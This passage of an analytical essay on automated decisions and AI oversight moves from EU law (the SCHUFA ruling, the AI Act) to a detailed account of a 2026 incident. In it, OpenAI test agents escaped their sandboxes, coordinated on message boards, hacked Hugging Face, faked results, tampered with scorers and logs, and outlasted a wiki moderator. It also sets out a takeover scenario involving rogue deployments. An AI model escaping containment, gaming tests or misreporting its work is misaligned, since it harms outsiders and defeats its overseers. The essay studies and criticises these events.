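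The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the weights as confidential business information. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

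The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. Otherwise, neither company would have to give a useful explanation, because SCHUFA knew how the score was produced but would not count as having made a decision, while the lender made the decision without knowing how the score was produced. An employee's formal involvement therefore doesn't prevent a decision from being automated if the score largely determines the result.

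The implications for a model like the Dutch one are less clear. An official examined whether the parent was entitled to the benefit afterwards, without knowing the score, so the model can be seen as only allocating staff time. But selection itself delayed the payment before any official had opened the file, and a family that waits months for thousands of euros is arguably significantly affected. The selection could then count as a decision in its own right, made entirely by software. That reading is stronger where the delay is long and the money pays for a child's nursery place.

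The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, evidently takes the possibility seriously. In its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025), it urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other provisions.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would loosen the article by making clear that a company may treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter more to lenders than to a tax authority, which does not deal with parents by contract. The amendments would keep the SCHUFA ruling's broad idea of a decision but give companies more room to justify automated ones.

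### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone is entitled to essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

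A system that withheld both the score and its reasons from the reviewing official would struggle to meet these requirements. They do less to address how the system treats non-citizens as a group, which no official could have seen by reviewing individual cases. An official may understand every output and be free to override it without learning of that pattern. Other parts of the Act, on risk management and the quality of training data, address this problem more directly.

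The details depend on technical standards for how developers comply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard covering human oversight was still a working draft early in 2026. The delay gave the Commission an argument for postponing the obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect six days before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agency that scores benefit claims already has to satisfy the GDPR, but until December 2027 Article 14 does not oblige anyone to make the score intelligible to the official who acts on it.

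## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and nobody there noticed until a week after it was over. Nobody at OpenAI was reading what the agents did, whereas the Dutch officials at Toeslagen could at least open each file their model had selected. OpenAI had nonetheless chosen the test, the conditions and the amount of monitoring.

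Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers what its staff saw and decided. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, analysed the agents' messages and logs in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### The test and its missing safeguards

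The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives software with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data called a "flag", which proves that it got in. The instructions restricted the agent to the specified flaw, and it would fail if it got the flag another way. OpenAI therefore set the goal and ruled out most ways of reaching it.

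OpenAI's commercial products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions for the model to stay within bounds, and in some cases a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI ran the test without these safeguards to find out the most its models could do. Instead, it isolated each agent in a "sandbox", a virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal service that many sandboxes shared, and this service could reach the internet.

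About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, failed to get out through the package service, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it if they found it. Others discovered such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

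By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

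The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, blocked the route to administrator control and built a new copy, which also erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had known about the board, and so had the team that saw it in May. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

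### The attack and its discovery

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. That evening, an agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task concluded that it could not solve the task as intended and posted a request for ideas on the new package service. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. These agents were a minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

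On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents combined these logins with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access on several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

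About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. Early on 12 July, many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of all this. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data.

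OpenAI found out because the agents also attacked its own research systems, where they broke in deeper on 19 July and set off an alert. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. OpenAI began shutting down the tests and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It had taken nine days to connect its agents to the attack, in which they had gained control within half a day.

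This resembles Wiener's machine that finishes before its operator understands what it is doing. But OpenAI could have looked sooner, because its models write out their reasoning as they work, and another model can read this text and raise an alarm. The company already monitored reasoning in this way, but mainly for agents that wrote its internal software, not for research runs, so it was in a similar position to the imaginary delivery firm whose accident figures nobody read. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and no outsider has tested it, but a company has little reason to invent evidence that it could have prevented its own accident.

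Hugging Face had to contain the attack and reconstruct the sequence of events. According to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, safety restrictions prevented it from using commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to analyse the attack, so it had to use another model. Hugging Face faced these restrictions even though OpenAI had removed such restrictions for the attacker. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders fuller access.

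The attack also affected people unconnected to either company. In a 28 July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Words such as "wanted" and "believed" here describe that reasoning and those actions, not feelings.

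The agents developed a universal cheat in less than four hours, according to a short summary of the findings by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. But they had also read the public paper about ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so any of the agents could have submitted the flag and passed.

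Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. Some tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with an easier one, and others tried to interfere with the scorer or alter the logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked some of the recorded results, though the cases Wijk and colleagues found were only small, obvious tests. The agents' stated reasons for altering logs concerned the automatic scorer, not human readers, but the changes could still have misled a person who relied on the logs to see what the agents had done.

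The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, or other clues about the scorer. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several motives: 97 had shown interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions to their tasks or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

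OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for test solutions, which resembles ordinary exam cheating. The later finding is more disturbing, because most of the agents already had an answer and attacked another company to learn how to use it without being caught. The numbers are approximate, since an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. On either account, the agents were pursuing OpenAI's objective of passing the test by steps it had not specified, some of which it had forbidden. This is autonomy of means on a much larger scale than in Samuel's checkers program.

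Some agents went further and helped others even when it hurt their own tasks. One agent, which had a large computing budget and had taken over PHASEONE10841's work, sent out hundreds of assignments. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would help the rest learn about the scorer. An agent named KAM1196A agreed to such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chances and could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A then seems to have run the experiment.

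OpenAI had told each agent only to complete its own task, so the agents' sacrifices for unrelated agents come closer to autonomy of ends than anything in the earlier cases. OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect whatever might be useful to the group. But the group's goal was mostly for its members to pass the same test, and several of the volunteers believed they could no longer pass it themselves. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on shared tasks, and it thinks the habit spread to agents it had meant to keep apart. The agents seem to have pursued their assigned objective on behalf of more agents than OpenAI intended, rather than adopted a new one.

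The group was also less disciplined than a conspiracy would be. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

### The agent that declined

In the samples the investigators checked, agents often wrote that what they were doing was not an intended part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." According to OpenAI, another agent sought to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that it had no permission. A different agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

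Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part. In their paraphrase of its reasoning, it worked out that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious and decided to avoid it. Other agents took part but held back from some actions. One had a stolen key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It did not use the key for that, but it kept exploring with other stolen logins. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset but worried that this would be manipulative. It asked the board for permission, and the agents dropped the idea.

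In these cases, the models could recognise a limit and sometimes acted on it, but this gives little protection when many agents run at once. A single refusal made no difference to an attack with about 700 participants, and the message board had needed only one agent to start it.

### How training rewarded cheating

The agents' behaviour is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI recalls a well-known example from a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The designers wanted the agent to win but had rewarded it for scoring points. Wiener's factory owner made a similar mistake when he asked for bottles instead of profit.

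A language model can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, with rewards from an automatic scorer. Suppose one training task is broken, so that no honest attempt can succeed. In 1,000 attempts, the model works honestly 990 times and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding system 10 times. Four of those 10 attempts find a way to pass:

average reward for honest work: 0 ÷ 990 = 0

average reward for looking for weaknesses: 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

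Training then makes the model look for weaknesses more often. If it does so in 100 of the next 1,000 attempts with the same success rate, it receives 40 rewards instead of 4, and the habit grows stronger. This can happen without any engineer's approval if the scorer cannot detect how the model passed.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found real cases of this. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, which it could only test from outside. It found a flaw in the test setup, gained access to the original and copied it, and the scorer rewarded it. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time displayed on it, but the practice social media site it was using offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the computer it was working on and changed the time, and it also received a reward.

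This kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks and block the cheats it finds, but says it cannot guarantee that all of its many tasks can be solved as intended. It also says that cheats are hard to separate from acceptable shortcuts, since users often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

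In ExploitGym, the trained model again faced the conditions that had rewarded cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw is useless in 30% to 40% of the tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

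The training explains how OpenAI's choices could have made the attack more likely without anyone intending it. Facebook's weights rewarded angry comments, and party staff learned to write them. OpenAI's model similarly learned to attempt break-ins because the scorer rewarded them. But the model found the particular method itself, and it worked faster and on a larger scale than any group of party staff could. However, the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, and a rise in cheating during one run does not prove that it caused the attack.

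### What the missing safeguards would have changed

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while it attempts ExploitGym. The company compared the plain instructions it uses for research models with its commercial setup, which consists of standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools, and found that the commercial setup can reduce these break-ins more than 100-fold. In a separate check on some of the runs from the incident, the second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

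If agents broke into outside systems in 20% of runs with the research setup, a 100-fold reduction would lower the rate to 0.2%. That is a large improvement, but 20,000 runs would still include 40 break-ins. The result is also preliminary and comes from the company that sells the products, and the company's use of "can" suggests that the reduction is not always so large.

It nevertheless weakens the idea that the behaviour was an unavoidable property of the models. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters, since it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so. That reason less clearly justifies leaving out an instruction to stay within the task, because the agents could still have attacked the programs assigned to them. Commentators disagree about whether omitting the instruction was negligent.

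OpenAI has also changed what happens after an alert. On 27 June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff do not respond quickly.

### The limits of the outside investigation

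Unlike the Royal Commission on Robodebt, which could compel witnesses and documents, the METR and Redwood investigators worked at OpenAI's invitation. Three people spent a total of six days at its offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident.

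They could not run the main model to test how it would have behaved under other conditions, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning. They state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except in a few places they identify. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

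Wijk and colleagues needed the models because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although agents using the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had done something malicious and deceptive. They noticed no lies from the model, but were not confident that they would have caught any. They also admit worrying, while drafting, about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

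Their account of what the agents did that week is still fairly reliable on the main points. They traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that their transcripts captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But everything known about the decisions of OpenAI's staff, from the team in May to the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, comes from OpenAI. The company says it is still reviewing why the early signs did not lead to a faster response.

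### The wiki incident

On 4 September Reuters reported an earlier case that OpenAI had not disclosed. From May 2026, agents had been using DseWiki, an old German-language website about programming that anyone can edit, as a message board. They swapped tips on cheating in tests and avoiding detection. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026) reports about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the four AI safety researchers who documented the case thought a different model had attacked Hugging Face. If so, building message boards was not limited to one experimental model.

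The work of removing the posts fell to the site's human moderator, who first noticed them on 2 June. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* reports that the moderator deleted pages one by one every evening for six weeks. The agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". At one point the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The moderator knew the pages were unwanted but could not switch the agents off.

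OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the Reuters report. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had regarded the case as similar to examples of misbehaviour already described in its safety publications. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events and that OpenAI was working on one. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as it learns more, OpenAI says it first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and later came to see it as the result of models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks.

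The difference affects who hears about an incident. Companies have established procedures for telling the victims of a security breach, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. It had been treating misbehaviour by models as a research finding to be written up later, even when someone outside the company was deleting the models' output by hand. Computers linked to OpenAI visited the wiki in June and the posts then fell sharply, so the researchers also suggest that the company discovered the activity that month. If they are right, someone at OpenAI knew before the company restarted the tests on 7 July that its agents were organising on an outside website.

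## Whether the agents went rogue or OpenAI was negligent

If OpenAI knew by early July that its agents were organising on outside websites, its critics have a strong case that it was negligent. Much of the public argument has instead been about the word "rogue", which appeared in headlines such as WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Some commentators say the word obscures a company's carelessness, while others say that quibbling over it obscures how little control developers have over their models. Both could be right, because a company can be careless with models that are also hard to control.

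### What "rogue" means

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, he says that OpenAI asked the agent to do something and the agent did it, by cheating. In an interview that the mathematician Häggström quotes in *Going rogue*, Oli Buckley of Loughborough University similarly said that the models had not developed an agenda of their own, and that people had relaxed the security controls and underestimated what the models might do to succeed. For both men, a rogue system pursues a goal nobody gave it, which is autonomy of ends.

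Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "rogue" to describe autonomy of means. He told Scientific American that the agent was rogue in the sense that a simple task had turned into something OpenAI clearly did not intend. To that extent, he and Woodward disagree only about what "rogue" means.

But they also disagree about a fact, and on this Hobbhahn is right. OpenAI had told the agents to solve each task through one specified flaw, so they did not just do what OpenAI asked. Hobbhahn says that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. In effect, OpenAI had given the agents two objectives, because it instructed them to get the flag in a particular way but had trained them by rewarding whatever passed an automatic scorer. When the two conflicted, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued the score. Whether they kept to their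 assigned goal depends on which objective counts as the assigned one.

Häggström accepts Buckley's facts but thinks that "didn't go rogue" wrongly suggests there is nothing to worry about. He compares the incident to a thought experiment in which someone tells an extremely capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine has no ill will toward anyone. But it can make more paperclips if it has more metal and electricity and if nobody switches it off, so it takes what people need to live and resists anyone who interferes. The catastrophe comes from the steps it chooses to reach its objective, which never changes.

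The paperclip thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who infers that a system without goals of its own is safe. The comparison is loose, however, because the paperclip machine follows its instruction to the letter, while OpenAI's agents had an instruction that ruled out what they did and often wrote that they were going beyond the test. More careful wording might save the people in the thought experiment, but it is less clear that better instructions would have protected Hugging Face.

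Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as saying that cooperation lets AI systems "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The best evidence for this is that the agents made sacrifices for one another. But most of what the group did still served to get its members through OpenAI's test, so the evidence that the agents formed new goals is much weaker than the evidence that they used unexpected methods.

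### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm. She quotes two security specialists who agree. Dan Guido called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams said that when a model escapes from a sandbox, the sandbox may simply have been built wrong.

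Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Critics who allege it need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take reasonable precautions.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected such an incident. She means this as a warning about how hard the models are to control, but it is also evidence that the incident was foreseeable, which helps Khlaaf's case. A company that expects its models to break out has good reason to build a stronger sandbox.

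Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, or run it on computers with no connection to the outside world, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. The agents needed software packages, but OpenAI could probably have copied these onto the isolated computers beforehand. With a real air gap, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they tried.

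Stephen Casper of Harvard also criticised the monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI said it had added a check on an agent's full sequence of actions, and Casper was surprised that it had not had one before. Such a check matters because an agent might download a package, read a settings file and open a connection, actions that each look harmless alone but together amount to a break-in.

Khlaaf is therefore probably right about this particular test. Toner writes that the best scientists and engineers in the world still don't know how to prevent such an incident, but the two claims are mostly compatible if Khlaaf is talking about the break-in and Toner about the models' tendency to attempt one. An air gap can prevent a break-in even if nobody knows how to remove that tendency. It is no use, however, for an agent that books travel or repairs a website, because the agent has to be online to do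 its job.

Saxe partly defends OpenAI, saying that the testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years, but that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to damage real systems. Precautions that suited last year's model can become inadequate before anyone notices. That would excuse OpenAI's surprise in May, but it is a poor excuse for restarting the tests in July after finding that someone or something had taken over the package service. Klonick, Guido and Williams made their criticisms before OpenAI published this sequence of events in August, and the sequence supports those criticisms better than anything they knew at the time.

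The August reports also strengthened the other side's case. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, notes that the outside investigators found only three to six examples of agents considering whether to alert a human to the hacking, cheating or other bad behaviour. None of those agents alerted anyone.

### The apology as advertisement

Klonick's more unusual charge is that OpenAI's July statement on the incident presented a badly built sandbox as proof of how capable the models were, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face in its programme for trusted defenders, which made the victim a customer for the technology that had attacked it. Klonick borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps promote its products. She adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares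 to the public.

She does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack, but others have. Häggström criticises the Swedish robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström for suggesting that it might have been a publicity stunt. Newton heard the same theory from readers on the social network Bluesky and called it ridiculous in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The theory is hard to reconcile with the facts, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

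Klonick's own claim is more plausible, though it fits the July statement better than the August report, in which OpenAI admitted that its staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. Newton doubts that a company gains much from looking powerful if it also looks unable to control its product. But a company can have a selfish reason to say something true, and the outside investigators who read the agents' transcripts confirmed that the agents had organised the attack themselves.

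### Whether calling software an agent shifts the blame

Khlaaf also objects to the language of autonomy and intent, which she says lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility". *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) had made the general argument the year before. It treats agency as a status that people confer on something in a particular social or legal setting, rather than a property it has by itself. Companies may therefore have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the model.

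The argument intensified at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as three successive "secret AI civilizations". The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* points out that the same event can be described as an attack by OpenAI, after it lost control of its tools, or as an attack by civilisations. According to Blaze Media's *Now they’re saying the AIs built ‘secret civilizations’* (2026), an OpenAI researcher known as Roon defended the word "civilizations" because the agents had carried out complex joint research and engaged in forms of trade. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) gives a simpler reason for the word's appeal. The models calculate with numbers but communicate in English, so their message board looked like a group of people talking.

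The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects even to the word "wanted", because AI systems have no wants or needs. An article on AIhub makes a similar objection to the word "autonomy". Immanuel Kant used it for the capacity of rational beings to give themselves moral law, which was why they could be responsible for what they did. Engineers use it for a machine that works without a person directing it from moment to moment. Confusing the engineers' meaning with Kant's is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

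This is a good argument against blaming the agents, but it does not show that they lacked autonomy in the engineers' sense. Häggström's argument requires only that kind of autonomy. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) separates agency from moral responsibility. She counts anything that brings about change as an agent, including a chemical, and reserves "moral agent" for those whom a society holds responsible.

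One of Newton's critics on Bluesky went further and claimed that the only intent came from the prompt that started the agents. But the agents did not use the flaw that the prompt specified, so a complete explanation also has to include what the models learned in training and what they read on the message board, though it need not include feelings.

Talk of rogue machines doesn't always protect the company, either. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", but under his bill the companies would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Hobbhahn, who also accepts the word "rogue", told Scientific American, "You're building the AI. You have to be able to contain it."

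His reasoning is sound, because an owner who knows that her dog bites has to take more care than other owners. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, gives another reason why autonomy cannot excuse the company. A human operator who considers breaking a rule knows she may lose her job. A model has no career and prison cannot deter it, so only the people and organisations around it can face consequences. DeBardeleben thinks "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place, but he still considers it important that the system chose individual steps nobody had directed.

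Khlaaf makes the opposite mistake. Negligence would explain how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did. OpenAI may have neglected basic precautions with agents that devised the attack themselves. Newton makes the same point in his first article, where he says that the company was responsible for its models and did not fully control them.

### How close the incident came to a takeover

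Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that compared with known cheating by models six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the agents had moved in the scale of their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their willingness to deceive, not giving a probability.

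She fears that another jump of this size could motivate agents to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running on an AI company's computers without its knowledge. She expects them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to detect them. If the company handed over more and more of its work, the agents could gain control of its operations, and governments and armed forces might by then depend on its products.

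Her conclusion depends heavily on how likely these later steps are. Suppose that four of them remain after agents have established a rogue deployment. If each has the same chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is:

at 50% each: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

at 90% each: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Cotra thinks that success at one step could make the next easier, which would favour the higher figure. Some evidence supports her. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents that set off OpenAI's alarm on 19 July were in a separate test and had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found keys that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and these helped them gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. The earlier agents' break-in therefore helped the later ones, whether or not it was meant to.

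But the agents were not trying to take over anything, and Cotra herself says they made little effort to be sneaky. Her scenario depends on companies remaining careless as well as on how models behave, because it requires the company to keep supplying computing power, hand over more work and fail to notice what is happening.

### Kill switches, audits and a slowdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems. Klonick thinks this solves the wrong problem, and the July events support her view. OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any moment, but its staff either did not know what the agents were doing or did not think it serious enough. A better switch would not have helped, just as stronger muscles would not help Wiener's ataxia patient. Klonick also warns that bad regulation is hard to get rid of, citing cookie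 notices on websites. But the bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which she wants too.

Klonick and Toner have different fears but recommend much the same thing. Both complain that existing rules largely ignore what AI companies do with models before release, which is when this attack happened. Klonick wants independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. Toner suggests running the usual pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model a company uses internally. She says governments might later place inspectors inside AI companies, as they already do in large banks.

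The main policy disagreement is over how fast to develop AI. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter asking the US government to plan for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced AI. Newton is sympathetic, and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligent AI. If Klonick is right that AI companies are ordinary firms that cut corners, a careful company could keep developing models as fast as it likes. Ethan Perez, who leads an Anthropic team working on making models behave as intended, says no company has a robust solution. If he is right, better security would still help, but mainly by giving researchers time to find one.

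### What evidence would separate the two explanations

Further break-ins would not settle the argument by themselves. Häggström notes that Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement. The two companies may have been careless in the same way, or they may both have built models they cannot control.

Counting attempts and successes separately would be more useful. Suppose agents try to leave a sandbox in 200 of 1,000 test runs and succeed in 50. A better sandbox might reduce the successes to zero without changing the number of attempts. If an outside team found that a plain instruction to stay within the task reduced the attempts from 200 to 2, Khlaaf's explanation would look much stronger, because OpenAI would have omitted a simple safeguard that worked. If the agents still tried to leave in 150 runs despite the instruction, Toner's worry would be justified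 even if the sandbox stopped every attempt. OpenAI's own comparison of its research and commercial setups supports Khlaaf's explanation, but no outsider has confirmed it.

Researchers could also test Clark's claim about goals by giving an agent a task it can finish honestly, telling it that it has passed, and leaving it with access to a message board where other agents ask for help with unrelated work. If the agent stopped, it would be pursuing the objective it had been given. If it repeatedly broke rules to help the others, with nothing in its instructions or training to reward this, that would be some evidence of autonomy of ends.

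None of these experiments would show how careful OpenAI's staff had been. That depends on what they knew on 27 June and 7 July and what alternatives they considered, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine either. If someone had proposed cutting off the internet and a manager had refused because it would delay the results, the case for negligence would be very strong. If the staff honestly believed that rebuilding the package service had solved the problem, they made a bad mistake about a system they did not understand, and the question would be whether they should have restarted it before they understood it.

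## How often AI agents exceed their instructions

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and, reportedly, Meta attacked outside organisations during security tests. But the agents' task in these tests was to hack something, usually with the normal filters switched off. The results are therefore little evidence of how often an agent oversteps when its job is to book a flight or tidy a spreadsheet.

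### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered its own case on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test computer. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that agents were trying to break into "cyber ranges", simulated networks built as targets. AISI had given the agents live internet access to download tools and had disabled the developers' filters against hacking. Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting outside the simulation since 25 July.

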